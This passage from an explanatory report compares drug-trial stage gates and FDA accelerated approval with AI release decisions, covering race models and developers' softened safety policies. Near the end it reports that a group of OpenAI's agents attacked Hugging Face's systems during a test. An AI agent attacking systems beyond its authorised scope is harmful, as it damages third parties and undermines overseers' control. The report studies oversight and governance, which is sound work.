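| Phase II to phase III | 28.9% | 28% | 370 |
| Phase III to application | 57.8% | 55% | 63 |
| Application to approval | 90.6% | 92% | 8 |
| Phase I to approval | 7.9% | 6.7% | 921 |

The overall rate is the four steps multiplied together. For 2011–2020 that is

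0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

The fall to 6.7% may not continue. Citeline's *2026 completed clinical trials report* (2026) found that significantly more trials met their main goal in 2025. Those results are too recent to affect either column.

The FDA is a good example of a strict gate with a low kill rate. It stops only 8 of the 921 failures, fewer than one in a hundred, because companies know what evidence it expects and most drop a drug that lacks it before they apply. The FDA also sends applications back, and a company that fixes the problem can still end up among the successes. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, 2014) examines why the FDA delayed or refused first applications.

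### Why estimates differ

Wong and colleagues put the overall success rate at 13.8% for 2000 to 2015. Most of the difference from other estimates comes from their method, because they got only 6.9% when they applied the usual method to the same data.

The usual method multiplies the rates for each phase, as above, using only the trials in the database. Wong and colleagues instead traced each programme from start to finish. If a drug appeared in phases I and III but not in phase II, they assumed it had passed a phase II trial that was missing from the database.

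An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 100 drugs enter phase I, 50 go on to phase II, 20 to phase III and 10 to approval, so the true rate is 10%. The database has no phase II record for 10 of the 20 drugs that reached phase III. Someone using the usual method would find 40 drugs in phase II and see only 10 of them continue, which gives

(40/100) × (10/40) × (10/20) = 5%

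Tracing each drug restores the missing records and gives the correct 10%. But it can restore records only for drugs that appear again later. If the database also missed drugs that failed without an announcement, 13.8% is too high. Wong and colleagues later corrected some of their figures for individual phases, but didn't list the overall rate among the errors.

Schuhmacher and colleagues found an average success rate of 14.3% for 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, with individual companies ranging from 8% to 23%. They counted each drug once, so a company that tests one drug against five diseases and wins approval for one has a success rate of 100%. Counting each disease as a separate programme would make it 20%. Their average gives each company equal weight, while pooling all 274 approvals and 2,092 drugs gives 13.1%.

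The overall success rate also depends on the mix of diseases being targeted. Wong and colleagues found a success rate of 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases.

These figures are not strictly kill rates, because Wong and colleagues treated a programme as over if the company had not advanced it within a set time, such as 540 days after phase II. A drug on hold for two years would count as stopped, even if nobody had decided to kill it.

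### Most candidates don't work

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) compiles the reasons earlier researchers gave for failures since 1963. On average, about 77% of the reasons were biological, mostly that the drug didn't work well enough or wasn't safe. Several members of the 2026 team belong to groups that promote alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in blaming animal tests for the failures. This matters less for the 77% figure, which comes from other people's publications.

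A critic replied that companies' decisions during development might explain many of these failures. A company might, for instance, have chosen the wrong dose. *Six decades of evidence* answers that such decisions haven't been shown to be the main cause, but it doesn't claim that there is only one.

The kill-rate formula given earlier helps show how many candidates must be bad. At the 2011–2020 rates, 71% of drugs stop at phase II. If companies wrongly stop one in five good drugs there, at least 64% of the drugs must be bad, even if companies stop every bad one.

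Besides many bad candidates, a high kill rate requires a gate that detects them and someone who acts on the results. Even with 64% of candidates bad, the lenient committee from the earlier example would have killed only about 11%.

### A test that is hard to argue with

In most phase III and many phase II trials, researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. Both groups should then contain about the same share of people who would have recovered anyway, so the company can't easily credit their recovery to the drug.

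The company also names its primary endpoint, the main measure of success, before it sees the results. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better than the comparison. If the company could look at ten unrelated measures afterwards and pick the best, that chance would rise to

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

Real measures overlap, so the increase would usually be smaller, but false passes would still become much more common. Essilor had similar freedom because it launched its lens without defining scratch resistance.

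Companies and other researchers do fail these tests. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* examined 50 trials and found a statistically significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 25, including 10 of the 15 industry trials. It left out another 31 trials because no report of the primary outcome could be found, and those may well have gone worse.

A fixed endpoint partly solves the problem Adner and Levinthal describe, that nobody can prove a project has failed. If a drug misses its endpoint, the company can still propose another dose or another disease, but it has to run a new trial and can't declare the old one a success.

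### Why the judge is outside the company

In 1962 the Kefauver-Harris Amendments required US drug companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. This put the burden of proof on the company. Cooper and Zhao propose letting a product proceed unless someone has a good reason to stop it, which would put the burden on whoever objects.

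Filipova and colleagues found average failure rates of about 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. Their data begin in 1963, so we can't use them to determine whether the law increased failures. The data do show that failure rates stayed high through large changes in science and regulation.

An outside judge matters most after the last trial. Suppose a drug would be worth $500 million if approved. A $150 million phase III trial is worth running only if the chance of approval is above 30%. Once the trial is over, applying might cost another $5 million, which any chance above 1% would justify. The company then has little financial reason to stop, even if the results are weak, so the decision can't safely depend on its judgement alone.

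The FDA meets two of the conditions for a useful separate gatekeeper. It gains nothing from sales of the drug, and its reviewers can examine the trial data themselves instead of relying on the company's summary. But it sometimes approves a drug before the company has finished proving that it works, which weakens the gate.

### Other drugs to pay for

A large company that stops one drug can spend the money on another. The 18 companies in Schuhmacher and colleagues' study averaged 116 drugs each in trials over the study period, so their executives could stop most of them without putting the company out of business.

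Companies also stop some drugs that might have worked. Norstella says that as more companies pursue the same diseases, many discontinue drugs that are neither the first nor the best of their kind. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 projects, also stresses that companies choose which compounds to advance partly by how much they expect to earn.

Epistemic AI says business reasons have overtaken lack of efficacy as the leading cause of terminations in phases II and III. It analysed 3,180 terminated trials from 2013 to 2023 and found that the termination rate had risen from 11% to 22%. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) found a much smaller rise in trial failures, of about one percentage point per decade.

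Epistemic AI's result seems to contradict the finding that 77% of failures are biological because the two analyses count different things. Epistemic AI counted trials that ended early. If a trial runs to its planned end and shows that a drug is useless, the company will probably drop the drug, but the trial doesn't count as terminated. Wong and colleagues found that 81% of phase II trials and 85% of phase III trials were completed, so a count of terminated trials misses many scientific failures.

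The labels are also unreliable. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* classed a drug as a medical failure if it had significant safety problems or missed its primary endpoint, and as a commercial failure if its development stopped for two years or more. Filipova and colleagues classed undisclosed reasons as non-biological. A disappointing drug that a company quietly drops could therefore count as a commercial failure in the first analysis and a non-biological one in the second.

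A company that stops a drug for commercial reasons may only have had something better to fund, so the decision doesn't show that the trial caught a bad drug. It can be right for the company and still deprive patients of a drug that works.

### Small companies with one drug

Managers find it harder to stop developing a drug when they have no other drugs to fund. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, and compared large, established companies with smaller ones that had not yet developed a drug successfully.

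The small companies were more likely to move a drug from phase I to phase II. But their phase II results were much less promising, and their phase II drugs were less likely to reach phase III or win approval. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of single-product companies were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug, even when stopping would have been better for shareholders.

Having worse drugs could explain the small companies' poor results, but not why they advanced more of those drugs after phase I. The pattern was also stronger among small companies with large cash reserves, which can pay for the next trial without having to persuade new investors. This resembles Guler's finding that venture capital firms with less spare money seemed better at ending failing investments.

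The same evidence is encouraging about the later gate. Before the companies paid for phase III, phase II trials exposed many of the weak drugs that these managers had let through.

### How AstraZeneca changed its criteria

Large companies also let too many weak drugs through. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's small-molecule (conventional chemical) drug projects from 2005 to 2010. According to BioCentury's *AZ turns in a report card for its 5R framework* (2018), AstraZeneca had been bringing more drugs into late-stage development than the industry average, but more of them failed there. This suggests that weak drugs were passing the earlier gates, though poor judgement could have caused this as easily as reluctance to stop projects.

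In 2011 AstraZeneca began to judge projects on five things, which it called the five Rs:

- **Right target:** whether the drug acts on something in the body that really drives the disease.
- **Right tissue:** whether enough of it reaches the part of the body where it has to work.
- **Right safety:** whether patients can take an effective dose without unacceptable harm.
- **Right patient:** whether the company can identify the people most likely to benefit.
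- **Right commercial potential:** whether the drug would be worth selling.

These are mostly questions about whether the drug is likely to succeed, not whether the team has finished its tasks.

BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018) reports that 4% of candidates completed phase III in 2005–2010, compared with 19% in 2012–2016. This is AstraZeneca's own comparison, and *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* says the company started from below the industry average, so some improvement was likely even without new criteria. BioCentury also noted that the later projects used well-established targets, which may have been easier.

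The later period, 2012 to 2016, was also too short for many drugs to go through all three phases, whose median trial lengths add up to more than eight years. The 19% must largely combine the results of drugs at different stages. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted 17 approvals from 129 AstraZeneca drugs between 2006 and 2022, or 13%, which is about average for a large company.

Pfizer reported a similar improvement. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* says the company's phase II success rate rose from 19% to 53% when it used biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what a drug is doing in the body. Wong and colleagues found that programmes using biomarkers to select patients had an overall success rate of 10.3%, against 5.5% for programmes that did not. Both results fit the idea that better early evidence prevents late failures, but neither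 comes from an experiment, and companies may have had biomarkers mainly for diseases they already understood well.

### What other fields could copy

Any company can write down its main test before it sees the results, and many could include a fair comparison. The maker of the leak sensor could install it in randomly chosen homes and compare their water damage with the damage in similar homes that didn't get one. A company can put its most informative test just before its largest expense, and keep other projects ready to use the money. AstraZeneca's experience suggests that it helps to ask early why a project should work, although how much it helps is uncertain.

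An outside judge is harder to copy because a company can overrule any judge it appoints. The FDA can keep a drug off the market because the law forbids selling it without approval. Congress also wrote a stage gate for weapons programs into law, but it left the final decision to the Defense Department, which wanted the weapons.

Some of the causes are largely specific to drugs. Most candidates fail because of human biology, however well the company manages them, so a field with better candidates shouldn't aim for the same kill rate. Drug companies can also test one product on thousands of fairly similar patients, while a defence ministry can't run a thousand versions of a missile programme and compare them.

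Drug companies and AI developers also spend their money in a different order. A drug company's most expensive trial comes after phase II, which gives it a strong reason to stop there. An AI developer has already paid for training when it reaches its release gate, so its position is more like that of a drug company after phase III, when going ahead costs little and the company has the least financial reason to stop.

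## What happens when approval comes first and the proof is promised for later?

The FDA's accelerated approval procedure gives some drugs a conditional pass. Since 1992, it has let companies sell these drugs before anyone has shown that they help patients live longer or feel better, but the companies must finish the proof while they sell them. The FDA created the procedure in response to the AIDS crisis, when the usual trials delayed new treatments for people who were dying.

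### A surrogate now, a trial later

Trials for ordinary approval usually measure how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live, which can take years. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measure that researchers use to predict those results. Lower LDL cholesterol, for example, predicts a lower risk of heart disease so reliably that the FDA accepts it for ordinary approval (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, 2026). For accelerated approval, a surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether the benefit is real.

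In June 2020 the FDA approved the lung cancer drug Zepzelca for patients whose cancer had grown despite chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes the confirmatory trial, which randomly assigned 724 such patients to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose combined with another drug, or standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on chemotherapy. Zepzelca caused fewer serious side effects but did not help patients live longer. The FDA withdrew its approval for this use in September 2026.

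The 2020 approval was not necessarily a false pass, because the FDA had promising evidence at the time and accepts that some drugs with accelerated approval will turn out not to work. The system depends on companies finishing their trials and on the FDA acting when the results are bad.

### How often companies keep the promise

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 review by the US health department's inspector general, counted 278 accelerated approvals through the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had a trial to finish, and 35 of the 104 had missed at least one original deadline. Four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late.

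Researchers have followed cancer drugs more closely, counting each approved use of a drug as one indication. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) tracks every cancer indication approved this way from 1992 to 2022. *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers those approved from 2013 to 2017, all of which had at least five years for their trials.

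| | Approvals | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Trial still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, all drugs, 1992–2021 | 278 | no figure | 13% | 104 (37%) |
| Tibau and colleagues, cancer, 1992–2022 | 167 | 102 (61%) | 31 (19%) | 34 (20%) |
| Liu and colleagues, cancer, 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) |

Drugs often receive full approval without proof that they help patients. OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* reports that only 43% of the 46 indications in the last row, or 20, had shown a clinical benefit. Since 29 had full approval, at least nine had received it without showing that patients lived longer or better. The FDA can accept a surrogate for full approval too, and Liu and colleagues found that 60% of the 48 conversions they examined relied on one. Some of those drugs may still help patients, but the trials didn't show it.

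Withdrawals may have become faster. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the time to withdraw a drug without a benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017. If those are the years of approval, part of the fall was inevitable, because a drug approved in 2017 had been on sale for about seven years at most by 2024 and could not yet have taken 9.9 years to withdraw.

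The newest count of late trials is from January 2026. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue requirements. Half were less than about five months late, and seven were more than a year late. This count isn't comparable to the inspector general's 35, because the inspector general counted drug applications with a trial past its planned completion date, while they counted individual requirements by when the final report was due. They also give no total, so we can't calculate what share was late. Even a short delay can affect many people. One overdue trial concerned a lung cancer drug that about 34,000 to 36,000 Americans could be eligible to take.

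### Makena: twelve years on the market

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. Witten (2023) describes its approval in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*. In the first trial, women who took Makena were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial didn't show that their babies were healthier, and it wasn't designed to. The FDA judged that fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies, and approved the drug in February 2011 on condition that the company run a second trial.

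The second trial enrolled 1,708 women, almost four times as many as the first. It found no significant effect on the babies' health. It also found no significant effect on early births, which had been the reason for approving Makena in the first place. Withdrawal then took two and a half years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal, and the company asked for a hearing |
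| August 2021 | The FDA agreed to hold one |
| October 2022 | After a three-day hearing, advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during another trial |
| January 2023 | Witten, who had presided, recommended withdrawal |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdrew approval of Makena and its generic versions |

Covis, the maker of Makena, announced a voluntary withdrawal in March 2023, a month before the FDA withdrew its approval, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA officially withdraws approval of Makena*.

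At the hearing, Covis accepted that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit. It argued that the trial, conducted mostly outside the United States, had enrolled women at lower risk. Among the 1,708 women, it used a new measure to pick out 87 in whom Makena seemed to work, and it proposed selling the drug to women like them while it ran another trial. FDA staff found no effect in any of the groups that the researchers had specified in advance. Covis itself called its analysis "hypothesis generating", which can justify another trial but is weak grounds for continuing to sell the drug.

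Thirteen of the fifteen voting advisers said the evidence didn't show that Makena worked, and one said it did. The other abstained because the evidence didn't show that Makena was ineffective either. This is the problem Adner and Levinthal described in companies, where nobody can prove that a project has failed. The law partly avoids it, because the FDA can act when the confirmatory trial fails to verify the benefit, without having to prove that the drug is useless. But the law says only that the FDA "may" withdraw approval, so the two sides could still argue about whether it should.

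### Aduhelm: a trial that never finished

The FDA gave Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency's advisers had voted against approval, and three of them resigned over the decision. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year per patient.

According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, a congressional investigation raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval to get around evidence for Aduhelm that was too weak for full approval. If so, the decision was closer to a waiver than to a conditional pass, because the FDA already had trial results on whether the drug helped patients, and they fell short of its usual standard.

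Biogen later discontinued Aduhelm and ended its confirmatory trial, and the approval ended in November 2024, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor. That trial will therefore never show whether the drug helped. Tibau and colleagues found that 31 cancer indications had also lost approval, nine of them because there were no confirmatory data.

These two drugs don't represent every accelerated approval. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) reports that the inspector general later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found that 21 had not raised concerns like those about Aduhelm. The three exceptions were Aduhelm itself, Makena and a drug for muscular dystrophy. IntuitionLabs notes that Leqembi, another Alzheimer's drug with accelerated approval, received full approval in 2023 after a confirmatory trial.

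### Why a drug is hard to withdraw once it is on sale

Approval reverses the company's reasons for finishing a trial quickly. Before approval, every month of delay costs it sales. Afterwards it already has the sales, and the trial may end them. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year and its confirmatory trial has an even chance of failing. If the trial finishes two years late, the company earns an extra

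0.5 × 2 × 200 = $200 million

on average. It doesn't have to sabotage the trial to benefit. It only has to do little about hospitals that are slow to recruit patients. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may have worked, but the programmes were paying before anyone knew.

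Selling the drug can also make the trial harder to run. Patients in a randomised trial may get the comparison treatment, and few will accept that risk if a doctor can prescribe the drug. The patient representative on the Makena committee said that if the drug were on sale, she would find a way to get it instead of joining a trial. But Covis argued that women would be reluctant to join a trial of a drug the FDA had withdrawn. One adviser agreed with Covis, but most did not.

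Patients and doctors also come to rely on a drug. Makena was the only approved drug for its purpose, according to Fortune (2023). Some women told the hearing that it had helped them, although a woman who took Makena and had a healthy baby can't know what would have happened without it. Others worried that withdrawal would most harm Black women, who have a higher risk of premature birth. Witten replied that no group had been shown to benefit, and that keeping an ineffective drug on sale could discourage companies from developing a better one. Use of Makena had fallen by 45% since the second trial was published, so many doctors had changed their minds without waiting for the FDA, but more than half of the earlier use continued.

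The drug stays on sale during this process. The company has to show that its drug works, but the FDA has to start and complete the withdrawal, so delay favours the company.

The same thing happens with drug approvals. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts objected that there was little safety data. It required a safety study of 300 patients after launch, but by the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21, as Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*. The FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug may have caused, one of the risks the study was supposed to examine. The agency has also concluded that it can no longer support the claim that Tavneos works. But Amgen, which sells the drug, declined to withdraw it, and it stayed on the market while the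 FDA offered a hearing, according to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026).

### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022, too late to apply to Makena. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and it can withdraw a drug by a faster procedure. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year.

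In later guidance, the FDA said it will count a trial as under way only if the trial has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and is progressing fast enough to meet that date. This prevents a company from satisfying the rule with only a plan. The FDA can make exceptions if the company justifies them.

Some evidence suggests that starting trials early helps. Among cancer indications that eventually lost approval, Tibau and colleagues found a median time to withdrawal of 3.8 years when a trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years when it was not. But these figures come from only 31 withdrawals, and the times varied widely within both groups. Companies that start trials early may also differ from others in ways that make withdrawal quicker.

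Zepzelca left the market for its failed use 110 days after its maker announced the trial result. That was much faster than Makena's withdrawal, but the company had agreed to give up the approval, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when a company resists. The FDA can win such a dispute, as it did with Oncopeptides over the blood cancer drug Pepaxto. The agency asked the company to withdraw the drug in December 2022, less than two years after approval, and the company appealed and lost, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA issues final decision to withdraw Pepaxto accelerated approval*. It is too early to say whether the reform has reduced delays in confirmatory trials, because many drugs approved under the new rules are probably still in them.

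### The case for approving early

Waiting for proof also harms patients, because some will die before a drug that works reaches them. Accelerated approval gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one type of leukaemia. Merck says its cancer drug Keytruda reached patients about three years sooner than it would have by the ordinary route. Merck has an interest in saying so, but Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite a seemingly independent estimate that accelerated approval of cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months per patient.

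Whether early approval is worthwhile depends on how many of the drugs work and how quickly the others leave. Suppose it brings drugs to patients three years sooner. In each year of use, a drug that works saves 1,000 years of life, and one that doesn't work costs 500, because patients suffer side effects or miss a better treatment. If 75% of drugs work, the average gain per drug from three years of early access is

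3 × (0.75 × 1,000 − 0.25 × 500) = 1,875 years of life

Each further year that the failures stay on sale costs an average of 125, so it would take fifteen years of delay to cancel the gain. If only 40% of drugs work, the gain is

3 × (0.40 × 1,000 − 0.60 × 500) = 300 years of life

and each further year costs 300. A single year of delay then cancels it.

The harm figures are invented, but the two success rates are close to real ones. Tibau and colleagues found that 77% of the cancer indications that had been either converted or withdrawn were converted. Liu and colleagues found that only 43% of the cancer indications they followed had shown a clinical benefit. The 43% probably understates how many of the drugs work, because a drug can work even if no trial has shown it. Still, the case for approving early is much stronger if the FDA can remove failed drugs quickly.

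### What makes a conditional pass enforceable

The best time to get the promised evidence is before approval, when the company has every reason to start the trial and patients who can't get the drug elsewhere have a reason to join. The trial should also measure the outcome the drug is meant to improve, because a second surrogate measure can satisfy the condition of approval without showing whether the drug improves that outcome.

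An approval that comes before the proof should expire unless the evidence arrives by a set date, like project funding with a fixed end date. If the approval in the earlier example expired on the date the trial was due, the company would lose two years of sales by finishing two years late. A strict deadline could take a good drug away from patients because its trial was slow, so the FDA would need the power to grant short extensions.

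Finally, the gatekeeper must be willing and able to stop the product after people have started using it. Even the FDA, which has the legal power to withdraw a drug, took two and a half years to remove Makena. A company that sets conditions for itself, such as an AI developer that releases a model before finishing its safety tests, has no outside judge or legal deadline unless someone imposes them. It can make stopping easier by limiting the first release to a few customers who know that their access may end.

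## Why does competition favour releasing an AI model over delaying it?

An AI developer can have sound financial reasons to release a risky model, even if its gatekeepers ignore the money already spent. A delay immediately costs the company money because customers wait or buy from a rival, and the company can estimate the loss. The harm a delay might prevent is uncertain, may come months later, and falls mostly on people outside the company. A developer could therefore eliminate escalation of commitment among its gatekeepers and still approve releases that leave everyone else worse off.

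### What a week's delay is worth

Suppose a developer could spend one more week improving a model's safeguards. The week would cost it $50 million in profit and remove a 1% chance that the model causes $100 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. Suppose also that the developer would bear 2% of any harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and that other people would bear the rest.

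| | Developer | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $20 million | $1,000 million |
| Cost of the delay | $50 million | $50 million |
| Net result of delaying | −$30 million | +$950 million |

If C is the cost of delay, p the chance of harm it removes, H the size of the harm and s the developer's share of it, delay pays the developer only when

s > C / (p × H) = 50 / 1,000 = 5%

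These figures are invented, but $50 million is not an extravagant cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts the third-quarter 2026 revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at $16.8 billion. At that rate, $50 million is about 4% of one week's revenue.

The 1% is much harder to defend in a meeting than the $50 million. A sponsor could say the chance is 0.1%, and nobody could prove her wrong. Delay would then still be worth $50 million to everyone combined, but waiting would be profitable for the developer only if it bore more than half of the harm. Experience won't settle the argument quickly either. If a developer released twenty models that each carried a 1% risk, there would be an 82% chance that nothing went wrong, in which case anyone who had asked for a delay would look too cautious.

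### When a rival will release anyway

Now suppose a rival is about to release an equally risky model. "Someone else will release it anyway" is a good argument if the danger is that criminals will use a model to break into computers, because they can use the rival's model and one company's delay prevents very little. But it is a poor argument if each model might do damage through its own behaviour, because the two risks add up and a delay still avoids about $1 billion of expected harm.

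Take the case of the criminals, with two developers, A and B. Each would bear 2% of the harm whichever model the criminals used. This is plausible because, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports, Anthropic has warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's model could damage the whole industry. Suppose too that $35 million of the $50 million a company loses by delaying alone would go to its rival, and that nobody would earn the other $15 million. Compared with an ordinary week's profit, the results in millions of dollars are:

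| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A: −15, B: −15 | A: −70, B: +15 |
| A releases | A: +15, B: −70 | A: −20, B: −20 |

Each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and lose $20 million each. If both had waited, they would have lost only $15 million each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to wait would benefit both companies and spare other people $960 million of expected harm, but either company could gain $30 million by breaking it. An executive can therefore sincerely want a rule that slows every company and still refuse to slow down alone.

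### The race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a more general model in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In the model, several firms race to build a transformative AI system. Each firm has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus s. The firm with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with probability s.

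A firm values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe win by another firm at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 1, a firm dislikes a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Suppose the firms know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second firm by d. The second firm can win by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It will hold back only if

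s − d ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ d / e

A leader will lose the race if it chooses a safety level higher than its lead divided by enmity (d / e). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without losing, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it can be completely safe without losing.

In the model, close races between hostile firms are the most dangerous, and the real race is close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the model has only one race and one winner, whereas real developers release one AI model after another and several can profit at once. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every firm equally. A developer that bears only 2% of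 the harm has even less reason to be careful than a firm in the model.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race took more risks with safety when they fell behind. Players in a game have much less to lose than a company's managers, but the finding suggests that the second-placed developer is worth watching as closely as the leader.

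### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers have written the same reasoning into their safety policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026.

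In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

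An appendix replaces the old pledge with promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable, highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good overall |
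| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these commits Anthropic to a delay when a close rival has weak protections, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation applies, and warns that it will often lack the information to be sure. Some of its promises apply regardless of what others do, such as maintaining its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons.

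thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic could reply that a promise it expects to abandon under pressure is worth little. Either way, the policy change is good evidence that competition can weaken a gate's criteria before any model has failed them, but it doesn't show that Anthropic released a particular model it would otherwise have held back.

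OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already allowed itself a similar exception. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 bars the release of a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk. But OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

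Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. Its four conditions make it stricter than a promise to match rivals, but if "more protective" means more protective than the rival, the least careful company still determines how far OpenAI can loosen its safeguards. OpenAI has promised to announce all such changes, so outsiders can at least count them.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with months previously. Its sources were anonymous, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. To tell whether competition was the cause, we would need to know what the testers left out and whether testing shrank most when a rival was about to launch.

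### Calls to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, and that two recent developments had persuaded him to act. AI was helping to build its successors faster than before, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. His company, Anthropic, committed itself only to the first of these proposals.

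Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. However, President Trump rejected the idea and China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would behave much like this, agreeing quickly to slow down together but promising little alone. Yet on 30 November Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, acting alone, had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei also proposed a US law to slow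 the leading developers.

Anthropic's delay is evidence against the idea that no company will slow down by itself, though its strength depends on how much Anthropic lost by it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date, and that its existing products kept arriving on schedule. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which Amodei acknowledged would recover some of the lost time. The delay was also partly meant to protect Anthropic's own property. Anthropic would bear much of the loss if someone stole its model, so it has more reason to delay to prevent theft than to prevent harm to strangers.

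OpenAI replied the same day with an essay asking for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after a security failure, and said the pause had set it back against competitors.

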